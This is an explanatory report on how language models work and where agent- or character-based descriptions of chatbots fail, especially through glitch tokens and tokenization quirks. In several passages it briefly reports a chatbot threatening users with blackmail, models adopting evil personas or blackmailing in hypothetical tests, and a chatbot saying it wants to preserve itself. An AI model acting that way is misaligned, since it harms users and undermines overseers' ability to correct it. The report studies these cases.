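# Abstraction leaks in language models: where agent and character descriptions break down

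## How a language model produces a reply, and ways to describe it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude produces its replies by repeating that prediction many times. Most users describe a chatbot much as they would a person, saying that it knows some things, wants to help and is patient. These descriptions predict much of what chatbots do, but they also fail, sometimes absurdly, because of details they leave out, such as how the software cuts text into pieces or picks one word from several likely ones. These failures are abstraction leaks, and recognising one takes some knowledge of both the software and the descriptions people use for it.

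### From text to tokens

Suppose someone types "Lyon is the capital of France, right?" into a chatbot, and the reply begins "Actually, the capital of France is Paris." The model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts the message into numbers. It cuts the message into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary.

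Most tokenizers learn where to split text by byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. The paper addressed translation systems, which at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle words outside them, such as unusual names or long German compounds. Byte-pair encoding starts by splitting every word in a body of text into single characters, plus a symbol that marks the end of the word. It then counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats these steps. The only setting is the number of merges, and each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary.

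In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, the program learns from four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Its merges include "lo", then "low", and "er" at the end of a word. The same merges later split "lower", which was not among the four, into "low" and "er". The program finds these grammatical-looking pieces only by counting, so its cuts fall in sensible places where frequent strings happen to be meaningful, but may not elsewhere. Merging can also leave unused strings. They mention "safeguar", which their program built on the way to "safeguard" and which then never occurred on its own in the training text. They found no such leftovers in their test texts and thought the problem easy to fix.

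Many current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters, so they can encode any input. The Lyon message would become roughly nine tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark.

### From tokens to the next word

Each token number selects one row of a large table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the list holds 4,096 numbers. These are among the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, which training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text better. The rest of the computation uses the token's row and not its letters.

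The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Gaperon. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a set of components that read the current lists and add something to them. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how well a "query" derived from that position matches a "key" derived from each position up to and including it. The head converts these matches into weights that sum to one, then adds a transformed copy of each position's contents in proportion to its weight. At the question mark of the Lyon message, some head might draw heavily on "Lyon" and "capital". The other main components, feed-forward networks, work on one position at a time. Some researchers read them as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the list triggers a stored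 addition to it.

Heads use only the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole message, and the model's prediction comes from there. A final table converts the list at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Every head and network adds to that list, so researchers can split the score of a token such as " Paris" into the amounts that each component added or subtracted. Many explanations of strange chatbot behaviour rely on these measurements.

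The scores, which engineers call logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the software chooses. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. It follows that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so only the gap between their scores matters, and the temperature stretches or shrinks that gap. Take three candidates for the first token of the reply, with invented scores of 5 for "Actually", 4 for "No" and 2 for "Yes", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

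| Temperature | "Actually" | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

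In the ordinary loop, the software does not go back to revise a token. If it draws "Yes", the next prediction has to continue from "Yes", and the most likely continuation may well be a sentence that agrees with the user about Lyon. Small chances also add up over a long reply. If the tokens that would spoil a reply together hold 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token reply has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. Many chatbots therefore discard the least likely tokens before each draw.

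### From a text predictor to a chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given only the Lyon question, it might write four more quiz questions, because the question could be the start of a page of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the simplest way to get conversation from such a model. The developer puts a hidden preamble before the user's message, written like the opening of a play. It contains a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, with the speaker's name before each line. The most plausible continuation is then what the described character would say next. The software stops the model at the end of the assistant's line, removes the speaker names, and shows the user the rest.

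Developers now also change the weights through post-training. They train the base model on conversations to make it more likely to give replies that people, or other models acting as critics, judge helpful, and less likely to give harmful or useless ones. Shanahan and colleagues note that the training that makes a model safer can also make it less creative.

Chat templates have replaced the play script. A template turns a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", into a single sequence of tokens, with special control tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. In its programming guide *Chat templates*, Hugging Face stresses that all models, chat-trained or not, just "continue a sequence of tokens". The format is a convention, and Hugging Face notes that two chat models may use different control tokens even when developers made both from the same base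 model. So the Lyon message reaches the model with markers that the user never typed, often after a page of instructions from the chatbot's operator. A mistake in applying the template changes the model's input even though the conversation on the screen looks the same.

Reasoning models add more unseen text, because their developers train them to write out working before they answer. The model generates this working token by token, in the same loop as everything else. The contents list of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two such models, places training for reasoning and tool use under post-training, after pretraining. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers not to show the raw working to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. The user can therefore see only the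 last few lines of a much longer text.

### Stances, agents and characters

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three "stances" from which a person can describe a thing in order to predict it. From the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, for example to predict that a branch will break when the snow comes. From the design stance, one relies on what the parts are for and assumes that they work, for example to predict that a bell will ring as a typewriter carriage nears the margin. From the intentional stance, one credits the thing with information and goals, and works out what it would be rational to do. Dennett's example is a chess computer. He wrote that the best programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, and that a human opponent did best to work out the strongest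 move and expect the computer to play it.

He saw the choice between stances as practical. The opponent takes the intentional stance towards the machine, the programmer the design stance and the repairman the physical stance, and these don't contradict each other. He thought the worry about whether the computer really has beliefs was misplaced, because his definition requires only that ascribing beliefs to it explains and predicts what it does.

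Nobody predicts a chatbot's replies from the voltages in its chips. The design stance suits the tokenizer, the template and the sampling software well, since people wrote them for known purposes. It suits the weights less well, because training set their values and no engineer assigned any of them a task. Dennett allows for design without a designer, as in natural selection, but researchers then have to discover what the parts are for, which for language models takes slow experiments.

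The agent description applies the intentional stance to a chatbot, which means we predict what the system will do from the beliefs, goals and reasons we ascribe to it. For example, if we say the chatbot has the information that Paris is the capital and the goal of informing the user, we predict that it will correct the remark about Lyon. Dennett acknowledged that such predictions assume a well-designed, rational system and are open to "short-circuit falsifications" that nobody could foresee from the intentional stance. He also observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise what they suppose the other party knows or wants (he must not have heard, he must not know English) and only later doubt that he is rational at all. The same habit leads people to explain a chatbot's strange reply by inventing a strange belief or motive.

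Shanahan and colleagues think the agent description misleads when people take it literally. They imagine a chatbot that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and says that France are the champions. A person who said this would hold an outdated belief in good faith, but the chatbot, they argue, says it because the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018. They therefore propose the character description, which predicts a chatbot's behaviour from the traits of the persona it presents. On their view, beliefs and goals belong to the role, not to the underlying model.

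Describing a model as playing a role is useful when that role changes. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine, running on a version of GPT-4, threatened some users with blackmail and declared its love to others. An agent description would have to attribute these replies to hidden desires that had surfaced. In Shanahan and colleagues' account, the opening instructions only sketch the character, each turn of the conversation adds to the sketch or overwrites it, and the conversation can drift towards the many rejected lovers and rogue machines in the training text.

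Shanahan and colleagues also warn against imagining the model as an actor who has studied one part in advance. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object without naming it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player then has the software generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot never chose an object at the start. The model generated each answer to agree with the earlier ones, and the set of possible objects shrank as the game went on. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the same is true of the character, because at any moment the model supports a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far. They credit this picture to the pseudonymous writer Janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators and the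 characters they produce as simulacra. The example depends on a chatbot that keeps no private notes. Shanahan and colleagues concede that a hidden monologue could record an object, and reasoning models now routinely write such monologues, though the surrounding software may not keep the note until the next question.

Even people who favor describing language models as playing roles disagree about how far the description applies. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that a chatbot that says it wants to preserve itself is only playing a part, but that there is little difference between playing an assistant and being one when the system makes plans, buys things and sends emails for a user. It adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might also narrow the gap between playing a character with needs and desires and having them.

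The most developed version of the character description comes from Anthropic, a company that builds chatbots. According to its paper *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, a model learns to simulate many human-like characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, without changing its basic nature. Anthropic compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, and leaves open how complete the account is and whether it will still hold with heavier post-training.

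### What a high-level description is good for

In the earlier example, the user believes that Lyon is the capital of France. Anyone who has used a chatbot for an afternoon can predict that it will politely name Paris. If the same user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, anyone can predict a refusal, probably with an offer of some lawful alternative. Neither prediction requires knowing the weights. One could in principle make the first prediction by taking the nine tokens, and the tokens wrapped around them, and calculating every layer by hand. Dennett said of the chess computer that such a calculation would work but would be "a pointless and herculean labor".

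A description such as "it corrects factual mistakes politely" saves work, and it also covers many wordings at once, including ones nobody has tried yet. If the user writes Marseille instead of Lyon, asks in Spanish, or misspells "capital", the tokens change, and so does practically every number in the computation, but the description still gives the same prediction. A step-by-step calculation would have to start again for each wording, and no single calculation would show what the wordings have in common.

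The prediction covers the substance and tone of the reply, but not whether the first token is "Actually" or "No", which is partly random at a temperature of 1. It holds because developers trained the model to behave this way. It may not hold for the chatbot's base model given the same nine tokens without the template, or for the finished chatbot when its input is far from anything its training covered.

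## What an abstraction leak is and how to test for one

The term "leak" comes from software engineering. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction is a simplified account of a system that lets people use it without knowing its insides. His first example is TCP, a set of rules that computers follow when they send messages over the internet. The network underneath is unreliable, but computers that follow the rules resend lost pieces, so programmers can usually act as if every message arrives. Spolsky points out that a damaged cable can still stop messages entirely, and an overloaded hub can make them arrive very slowly. To explain either problem, someone has to know about cables and hubs, not only that TCP delivers messages.

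Surfing Complexity's *Abstractions and implicit preconditions* (2020), a blog post about the essay, traces such trouble to preconditions. An abstraction holds only when the world is in a certain state, and the people who rely on it may not know which state. Descriptions of chatbots also have preconditions, such as a correctly applied chat template, which a user at a chat window cannot check. Spolsky advised learning what lies underneath. He wrote that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning," in a passage that Simon Willison quoted the next day in *Leaky abstractions* (2002).

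An abstraction leak in a language model is a case where a high-level description fails and facts that it leaves out explain the behaviour. A low-level explanation alone does not establish a leak, because every reply has one, since the software computed it. Analysing behaviour at a lower level can even make it harder to understand. In his 1984 book, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn cites a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, that a person's choices look capricious under too fine an analysis because a higher-level plan determined them.

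A description can also fail without leaking. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot's training text ends before a World Cup final. The user only has to correct the assumption that the chatbot has the latest news, and the agent description works again. It predicts that the chatbot will not know the result however the user words the question, and that it will use the result once the user supplies it.

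An unpleasant trait is not a leak either. Anthropic discusses models that adopt evil alter egos or resort to blackmail in hypothetical scenarios, and asks whether another character has replaced the Assistant. If so, the user needs a description of that character, which may predict the model's next threat quite well. There would be a leak only if something the character descriptions leave out, such as a faulty template, caused the change of character.

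Four days after Spolsky's essay, the blog post *Leaky Abstractions* (2002) objected that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so cannot fail. On this view, when an abstraction seems to fail, either the implementation does not conform to it or somebody picked the wrong abstraction. With chatbots, a bug in the software that chooses tokens is a fault in the implementation, while a user who expects a chatbot to see letters as a reader does has picked the wrong abstraction. It is often hard to tell which has happened, because nobody wrote a specification for the weights. The word "leak" is useful partly because we can use it without deciding which.

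### Telling the model the facts

Pylyshyn faced a similar problem in separating the human mind's fixed machinery, which he called its functional architecture, from the beliefs and procedures that run on it. His criterion in *Computation and cognition* (1980) was that the machinery's functions must be "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence them. *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) argues that the machinery may change with a person's biochemistry, but if it also changed in logically coherent ways with the person's beliefs, it could not serve as the fixed basis for explaining how beliefs change behaviour.

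His article *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999) explains the idea with everyday tasks. Solving a crossword and identifying a noise outside the window are both penetrable, because telling people something new changes what they do in a way that makes sense given the new information. But the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The philosophers Stokes and Bergeron dispute how much of human perception is impenetrable and argue that there are genuine cases of penetration. The criterion can be applied to chatbots whichever side is right about human vision.

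The test for a chatbot is to tell it the relevant fact, or give it a reason to answer differently, and see whether its reply changes to fit. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an event and drops it when the user produces a reliable source behaves as the agent description predicts. Simon Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) links to an experiment with a different outcome. The experimenter told two DeepSeek models to repeat a string and nothing else. When the string was the single token " Nameeee", with a leading space, the models responded as if it were emoji or a mathematical expression. The instruction was clear, and no plausible belief or goal explains why an assistant would not copy the string.

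Neither outcome is conclusive on its own. A behaviour may persist because the character is stubborn, which is itself a character trait. It may also change for reasons unrelated to what the user said, since any extra sentence alters the model's computation. A careful experimenter therefore adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length to some of the prompts. If that sentence improves the answers as much as the relevant fact does, the content of the fact did not produce the change. For the same reason, Pylyshyn counted an influence as cognitive only if it bears some logical relation to what the person knows.

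### Changing something the character cannot notice

A second test is to keep a message's meaning the same and change a detail that should make no difference to a reader. For example, an experimenter with access to the model can enter the word "capital" in "Lyon is the capital of France, right?" as one token or as two, "cap" and "ital". The text is the same either way, so a helpful assistant would have no reason to respond differently. If the chatbot usually corrects the user in one version and usually agrees in the other, the character description can't explain the difference. The experimenter needs many replies to each version, because replies to identical input can differ at ordinary temperatures.

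Ordinary software passes this kind of test. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider a computer that carries out the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on details such as the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues call a level of description causally closed when, as in this case, setting the high-level variables is enough to guarantee the high-level results. A chatbot's character would be closed in the same sense if the substance of its replies depended only on the character and on what the messages mean. It is not closed if splitting the same message into different tokens changes the substance of the reply.

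### Predicting new cases

People can usually construct a token-level explanation for a strange reply after seeing it. Pylyshyn described the same problem in psychology, where a theorist can adjust a computer model of the mind until it fits whatever the subjects did. He called this the "degrees of freedom" problem and proposed validating the parts of the model independently. By the same standard, a low-level account of a suspected leak should predict which new inputs will go wrong before anybody tries them.

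Pylyshyn reports that Brown, Burton and VanLehn could explain children's seemingly random subtraction errors, but only by assuming many detailed rules. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 45 to 52 − 17, and anyone who has worked out the rule can predict that the child will answer 55 to 71 − 26. Calling the child careless would not let us predict either answer. Likewise, an account of why a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 should let us predict other pairs of decimals that the model will get wrong, and some that it will get right.

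### Measuring a leak

It is also possible to put a number on a leak. Let B be the behaviour of interest, D the high-level description together with the meaning of the user's message, and L a chosen set of low-level facts. Then

leak = I(B; L | D) = H(B | D) − H(B | D, L)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(B | D) is the average uncertainty about the behaviour that remains for someone who knows the description, and H(B | D, L) is what remains for someone who also knows the low-level facts. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information, which is never negative and is zero when the low-level facts add no information about the behaviour beyond the description. *Towards designing artificial universes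 for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) describes this quantity as the information that one variable contains about another and that is not already in the third.

In an invented example, users describe a chatbot as an assistant that gets nine out of ten quiz questions right, which is accurate overall. Half of the questions end with an unnoticed stray space, and the chatbot gets 98% right without the space and 82% right with it. Someone who knows only the description has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer will be right. Someone who also knows whether the space is there has 0.141 bits for one format and 0.680 for the other, an average of 0.411. The leak is the difference, about 0.06 bits. In a second invented example, the chatbot is always right without the space and always wrong with it. An accurate description that ignores the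 space is that it is right half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the format removes all of it, so the leak is 1 bit, the maximum for a behaviour with two outcomes.

| Invented case | Right overall | Uncertainty from the description alone | Uncertainty with the format known | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% right in one format, 82% in an equally common one | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.058 bits |
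| Always right in one format, always wrong in an equally common one | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always wrong in a format that 1% of questions have, otherwise always right | 99% | 0.081 bits | 0 bits | 0.081 bits |

A leak that is small in bits can still make a large practical difference. In the top row, the chatbot is nine times as likely to be wrong when the stray space is present, yet the leak is only about an eighth of the small uncertainty that the description left. The bottom row adds a third invented case, in which a rare format always causes failure. Its leak is nearly as small because the measure averages over all questions, most of which don't have that format. It therefore helps to report the error rate for each format alongside the leak.

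The formula has the same form as a condition that researchers use to study how large-scale patterns arise from small parts. Rosas and colleagues take a detailed process X and a coarser process Z computed from it, such as the movements of individual particles and the number of particles in each half of a box. Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) writes this as a difference between two amounts of information that must equal zero:

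I(past of X; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z) = 0

Because the past of X fixes the past of Z, the left-hand side equals I(future of Z; past of X | past of Z). This has the form of the leak, with the future of Z in place of B, the past of Z in place of D, and the past of X in place of L. In one example from Rosas and colleagues, a walker moves at random around a network of nodes grouped into communities. The chance of entering each community next depends only on the walker's current community. Knowing the exact node as well doesn't improve predictions of the next community, so the description by communities leaks nothing. In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) use a one-step version of this conditional mutual information and allow for levels that are only approximately closed.

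This report extends Rosas and colleagues' condition to the ways people describe chatbots, and some of their results may not hold there. For instance, they prove that a process is informationally closed exactly when it is causally closed, so anyone who can predict it from its own level can also steer it from there. Their proof requires the coarse process to be a function of the detailed one. People arrived at the description "a helpful assistant" by watching chatbots, and nobody has shown how to compute it from weights and tokens. Rosas and colleagues also caution that the guarantee about steering holds only for a fully observed system, and users of a commercial chatbot do not see its operator's instructions.

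### What the measure should leave out

L must exclude the random draw that picks each token. Software usually generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so someone who knew the seed, the weights and the tokens could often work out the reply exactly. H(B | D, L) would then be zero, and everything the description left uncertain would count as a leak. Atay and colleagues say their own version relates to how much of the randomness at the higher level the lower level can explain. For a chatbot, counting the randomness of the draw as a leak would count against good descriptions. If a description gives a 70% chance that a reply will begin with "Actually", a reply that begins with "No" does not refute it. A low-level fact, such as a stray space, would be evidence against the description if it moved the frequency well away from 70% over many replies.

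Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the weights and tokens fix every word, and putting all the weights and tokens into L would again make every uncertainty look like a leak. L should contain a few named facts, such as the token split or the order of the options. B should be something the description is meant to predict, such as whether the chatbot corrects the mistake, rather than which word it starts with. The experimenter should choose both before looking at the replies, because with enough candidate facts, one will line up with the right and wrong answers in any small sample by luck.

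A description can leak nothing and still be poor. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing at the lower level helps to predict it. Similarly, "it guesses at random" leaks nothing if the chatbot does guess at random, but it gives the user very little information. Rosas and colleagues conclude that information measures alone are of limited use for finding the mechanism behind a process. A large leak shows that the format matters, but explaining why requires an account that also predicts new cases.

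The hardest part is deciding what counts as meaningless to the character. Someone who lists three restaurants may well put their favourite first, so an assistant that leans towards the first one could be reading the user correctly. Misspellings may suggest a child or a hurried writer, and a considerate assistant would answer each differently. Pylyshyn counts rough heuristics and even guesses as rational, provided that they don't treat meanings arbitrarily. By that standard, an effect of order or wording may belong in D, as evidence that the character is using. One way to find out is to tell the assistant that a computer shuffled the restaurants. The order then gives the character no reason to favour the first one, so a remaining preference for it would suggest a leak.

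## Glitch tokens and the personas people read into them

A glitch token makes a language model respond as if the input were something else. One example is the string " Nameeee", which two DeepSeek models could not copy. Researchers have found such tokens in dozens of models and can explain fairly well where most of them come from. The explanation involves the tokenizer and the table of embeddings, which a description of the model as a helpful assistant leaves out. Some of the replies are so strange that readers have taken them for glimpses of another personality.

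### How a token ends up untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, using a smaller body of text than the training data. Byte-pair encoding merges strings that are frequent in that text, so if the text includes the log files of an online game, a username or variable name may become a token. The developers then train the model on a different collection, which they have often filtered more carefully. If the log files are missing from it, the username stays in the vocabulary, but the model hardly ever processes it.

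Merging also leaves fragments behind. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined about two dozen models and found many little-used tokens that were only steps towards longer ones. For example, " TheNitrome" is a step towards " TheNitromeFan". Sennrich and colleagues' "safeguar" is the same kind of leftover.

Training improves a model by working out how much each of its numbers contributed to a wrong prediction and adjusting it. When a token does not occur in a text, its row in the embedding table plays no part in the computation, so the adjustment leaves that row alone. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, a row that receives no other change has, after n steps, a norm (its length as a vector) of

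norm after n steps = starting norm × (1 − ηλ)ⁿ

If the learning rate η is 0.0001 and the weight decay λ is 0.1, for example, the row shrinks to about 37% of its starting length in 100,000 steps and to about 5% in 300,000. Without weight decay, it keeps its starting values, which are usually small random numbers.

The final table, which produces the scores, behaves differently. The score of token i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is the token's row in that table and h is the list at the last position. Training reduces −log P of the correct token. With a softmax temperature of 1, the slope of this loss with respect to wᵢ is (Pᵢ − 1)h if i is the correct token and Pᵢh if it is not. In the simplest form of training, the row of a token that is never correct therefore moves by −ηPᵢh at every step, where η is the learning rate. The rows of all such tokens move away from the model's typical h and end up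 pointing in similar directions.

When someone types the rare string, the tokenizer still produces its token, and the model's layers receive only that token's embedding, which training barely changed.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the effect by accident while studying the embeddings of OpenAI's older GPT models. They had clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member. The same few odd strings kept coming up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these strings lay very near the centre of the entire set of 50,257 tokens. They found little about the strings online, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave bewildering answers.

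They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string. Over many attempts, ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions gave odder replies. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn" it gave "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. For many other tokens it replied that it hadn't heard or didn't understand. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 model still gave strange replies.

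The banana reply was also odd because the model's output varied even though Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature to 0, which should have made every reply the same. They guessed that the top candidates for the next token were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors were enough to change which one ranked first.

To see how many tokens behaved this way, the researchers asked the GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 tokens and kept the few thousand it got wrong. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374. They called about 241 of these "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". Both are pieces of familiar words that seldom stand alone, so ChatGPT seems to have corrected them rather than failed to read them. The other 133 or so made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or drew insults and other bizarre replies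 from the GPT-3 model.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the models. Many of the strings looked as if they came from Reddit threads, game logs and the back ends of shopping sites, which OpenAI might have left out of the training text. They called this a partial explanation, and they had no good argument for why such tokens should gather near the centre of the embedding space.

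### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned the suspicion into a method for finding likely glitch tokens without trying every string. When a model has separate embedding tables for input and output, they rank tokens by the norm of the input row, because an unused row stays small or shrinks. When a model uses one table for both, the output side changes every row at every training step, even for tokens that never occur, so the norm is less useful. For those models, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and look for other rows that point in nearly the same direction as the average.

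Neither measure proves that a token misbehaves, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. They use repetitive prompts in which an ordinary token would be a very likely continuation, and they confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the ranking could be checked against it. The ranking followed how often each token occurred in that data, from tokens that hardly appeared to the most common ones. Testing every token in OLMo's vocabulary instead of the top 2% raised the number of confirmed cases only from 175 to 191.

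The best evidence for the mismatch explanation comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo use nearly the same one, built from a public collection of text called the Pile. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 of the 993 tokens they tested as glitch tokens. OLMo was trained on other text, and they confirmed 178 of 993. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on how the particular model was trained and can't be determined from the string alone.

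### Low and high norms in gpt-oss

OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main chatbots, but in 2025 it published those of gpt-oss, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5. By that September, measurements of the gpt-oss embedding table had shown that about 936 of its roughly 200,000 tokens had norms of around 2, while the highest norms, for tokens such as " accordingly" and " code", were above 240. Nearly all of the low-norm tokens were placeholders or single bytes, including the bytes from F5 to FF, which Land and Bartolo note never occur in correctly encoded text. This fits the explanation that training never updated these tokens' embeddings.

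The strings that cause trouble in GPT-5 look different from the glitch tokens of 2023. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so the embedding must have carried some information about the word, though not enough to reproduce it. In gpt-oss, Abkhaz fragments and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites are among the non-English tokens with the highest norms, often above 200. Unlike the earlier glitch tokens, they also lie far from the centre of the embedding table, so a search for rows with small norms would miss them.

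Some of these tokens did occur in training, though probably not often. In a test of 50 of the Chinese ones, with four attempts at each, GPT-5 translated some correctly every time and others never. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, translated all of them correctly, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate. The number of times a phrase appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub correlated moderately with the number of correct answers (0.448), but the correlation is too weak to show that OpenAI took the phrases from there.

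The cause of the norms is less clear. Weight decay may have shrunk the unused rows, in which case someone who knew the training settings could estimate the number of training steps from the low group. A critic objected that this assumes a particular form of weight decay and separate input and output tables, and that a norm mixes several influences, so only experiments that remove them one at a time could identify the cause. Land and Bartolo had already allowed for the other possibility, that unused rows stay near small starting values. The conclusion that the model rarely or never processed the low group holds under either explanation, provided the tables are separate, but the estimate of training steps holds only under the first. Weight decay also doesn't explain why rare Chinese and Abkhaz tokens have unusually large norms, since it would have shrunk them too.

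### Feeding the model the same text as different tokens

All of this evidence linking training data to odd behaviour is correlational. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) intervened directly. They tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models from six tokenizer families, using greedy decoding. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of three tasks: repeating it exactly, spelling it out character by character, and counting its characters. By this definition, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens.

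These rates are much broader than "cannot repeat the token". Language models are often poor at spelling and counting letters, for reasons that concern ordinary words as well, and the next section deals with them. Counts for the repetition task alone are roughly half as large:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Fail to repeat | Fail at least one of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
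| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Even the repetition column is far above Land and Bartolo's figures. They confirmed 556 tokens, about 0.4% of the vocabulary, in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in the first row. Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy, so a reply of "website" to "bsite" would count as a failure. They also include tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out, and they test the whole vocabulary instead of the most suspicious 2%. Most of the tokens in the table are therefore probably not like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

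The intervention is possible because other tokens in the vocabulary can usually spell the same string, as "cap" and "ital" spell "capital". Tang and colleagues' example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library and a glitch token in one of their models. When asked about it, the model describes a game about building forts, but when the name is written "fort awesome", with a space, it describes the icon library. Someone using the agent description would conclude from the first answer that the model had not heard of the library, but the second answer shows that it had.

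Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would leave those strings as smaller tokens. This repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% of those in Qwen3.8-27B. But it also broke tokens that had worked, because the tokenizer may need to form a glitch token on the way to building a good one. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, it could no longer build "Infrastructure". The total number of failures went up in both models.

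Their final method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer and the weights alone and replaces only the numbers of the glitch tokens, just before the text enters the model. For each one, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string. It ranks them by a cheap estimate, keeps up to eight, and discards any that fail one of three basic checks. It then scores the rest on twelve test prompts:

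U = (failures fixed / 12) − 2 × (successes broken / successes before) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

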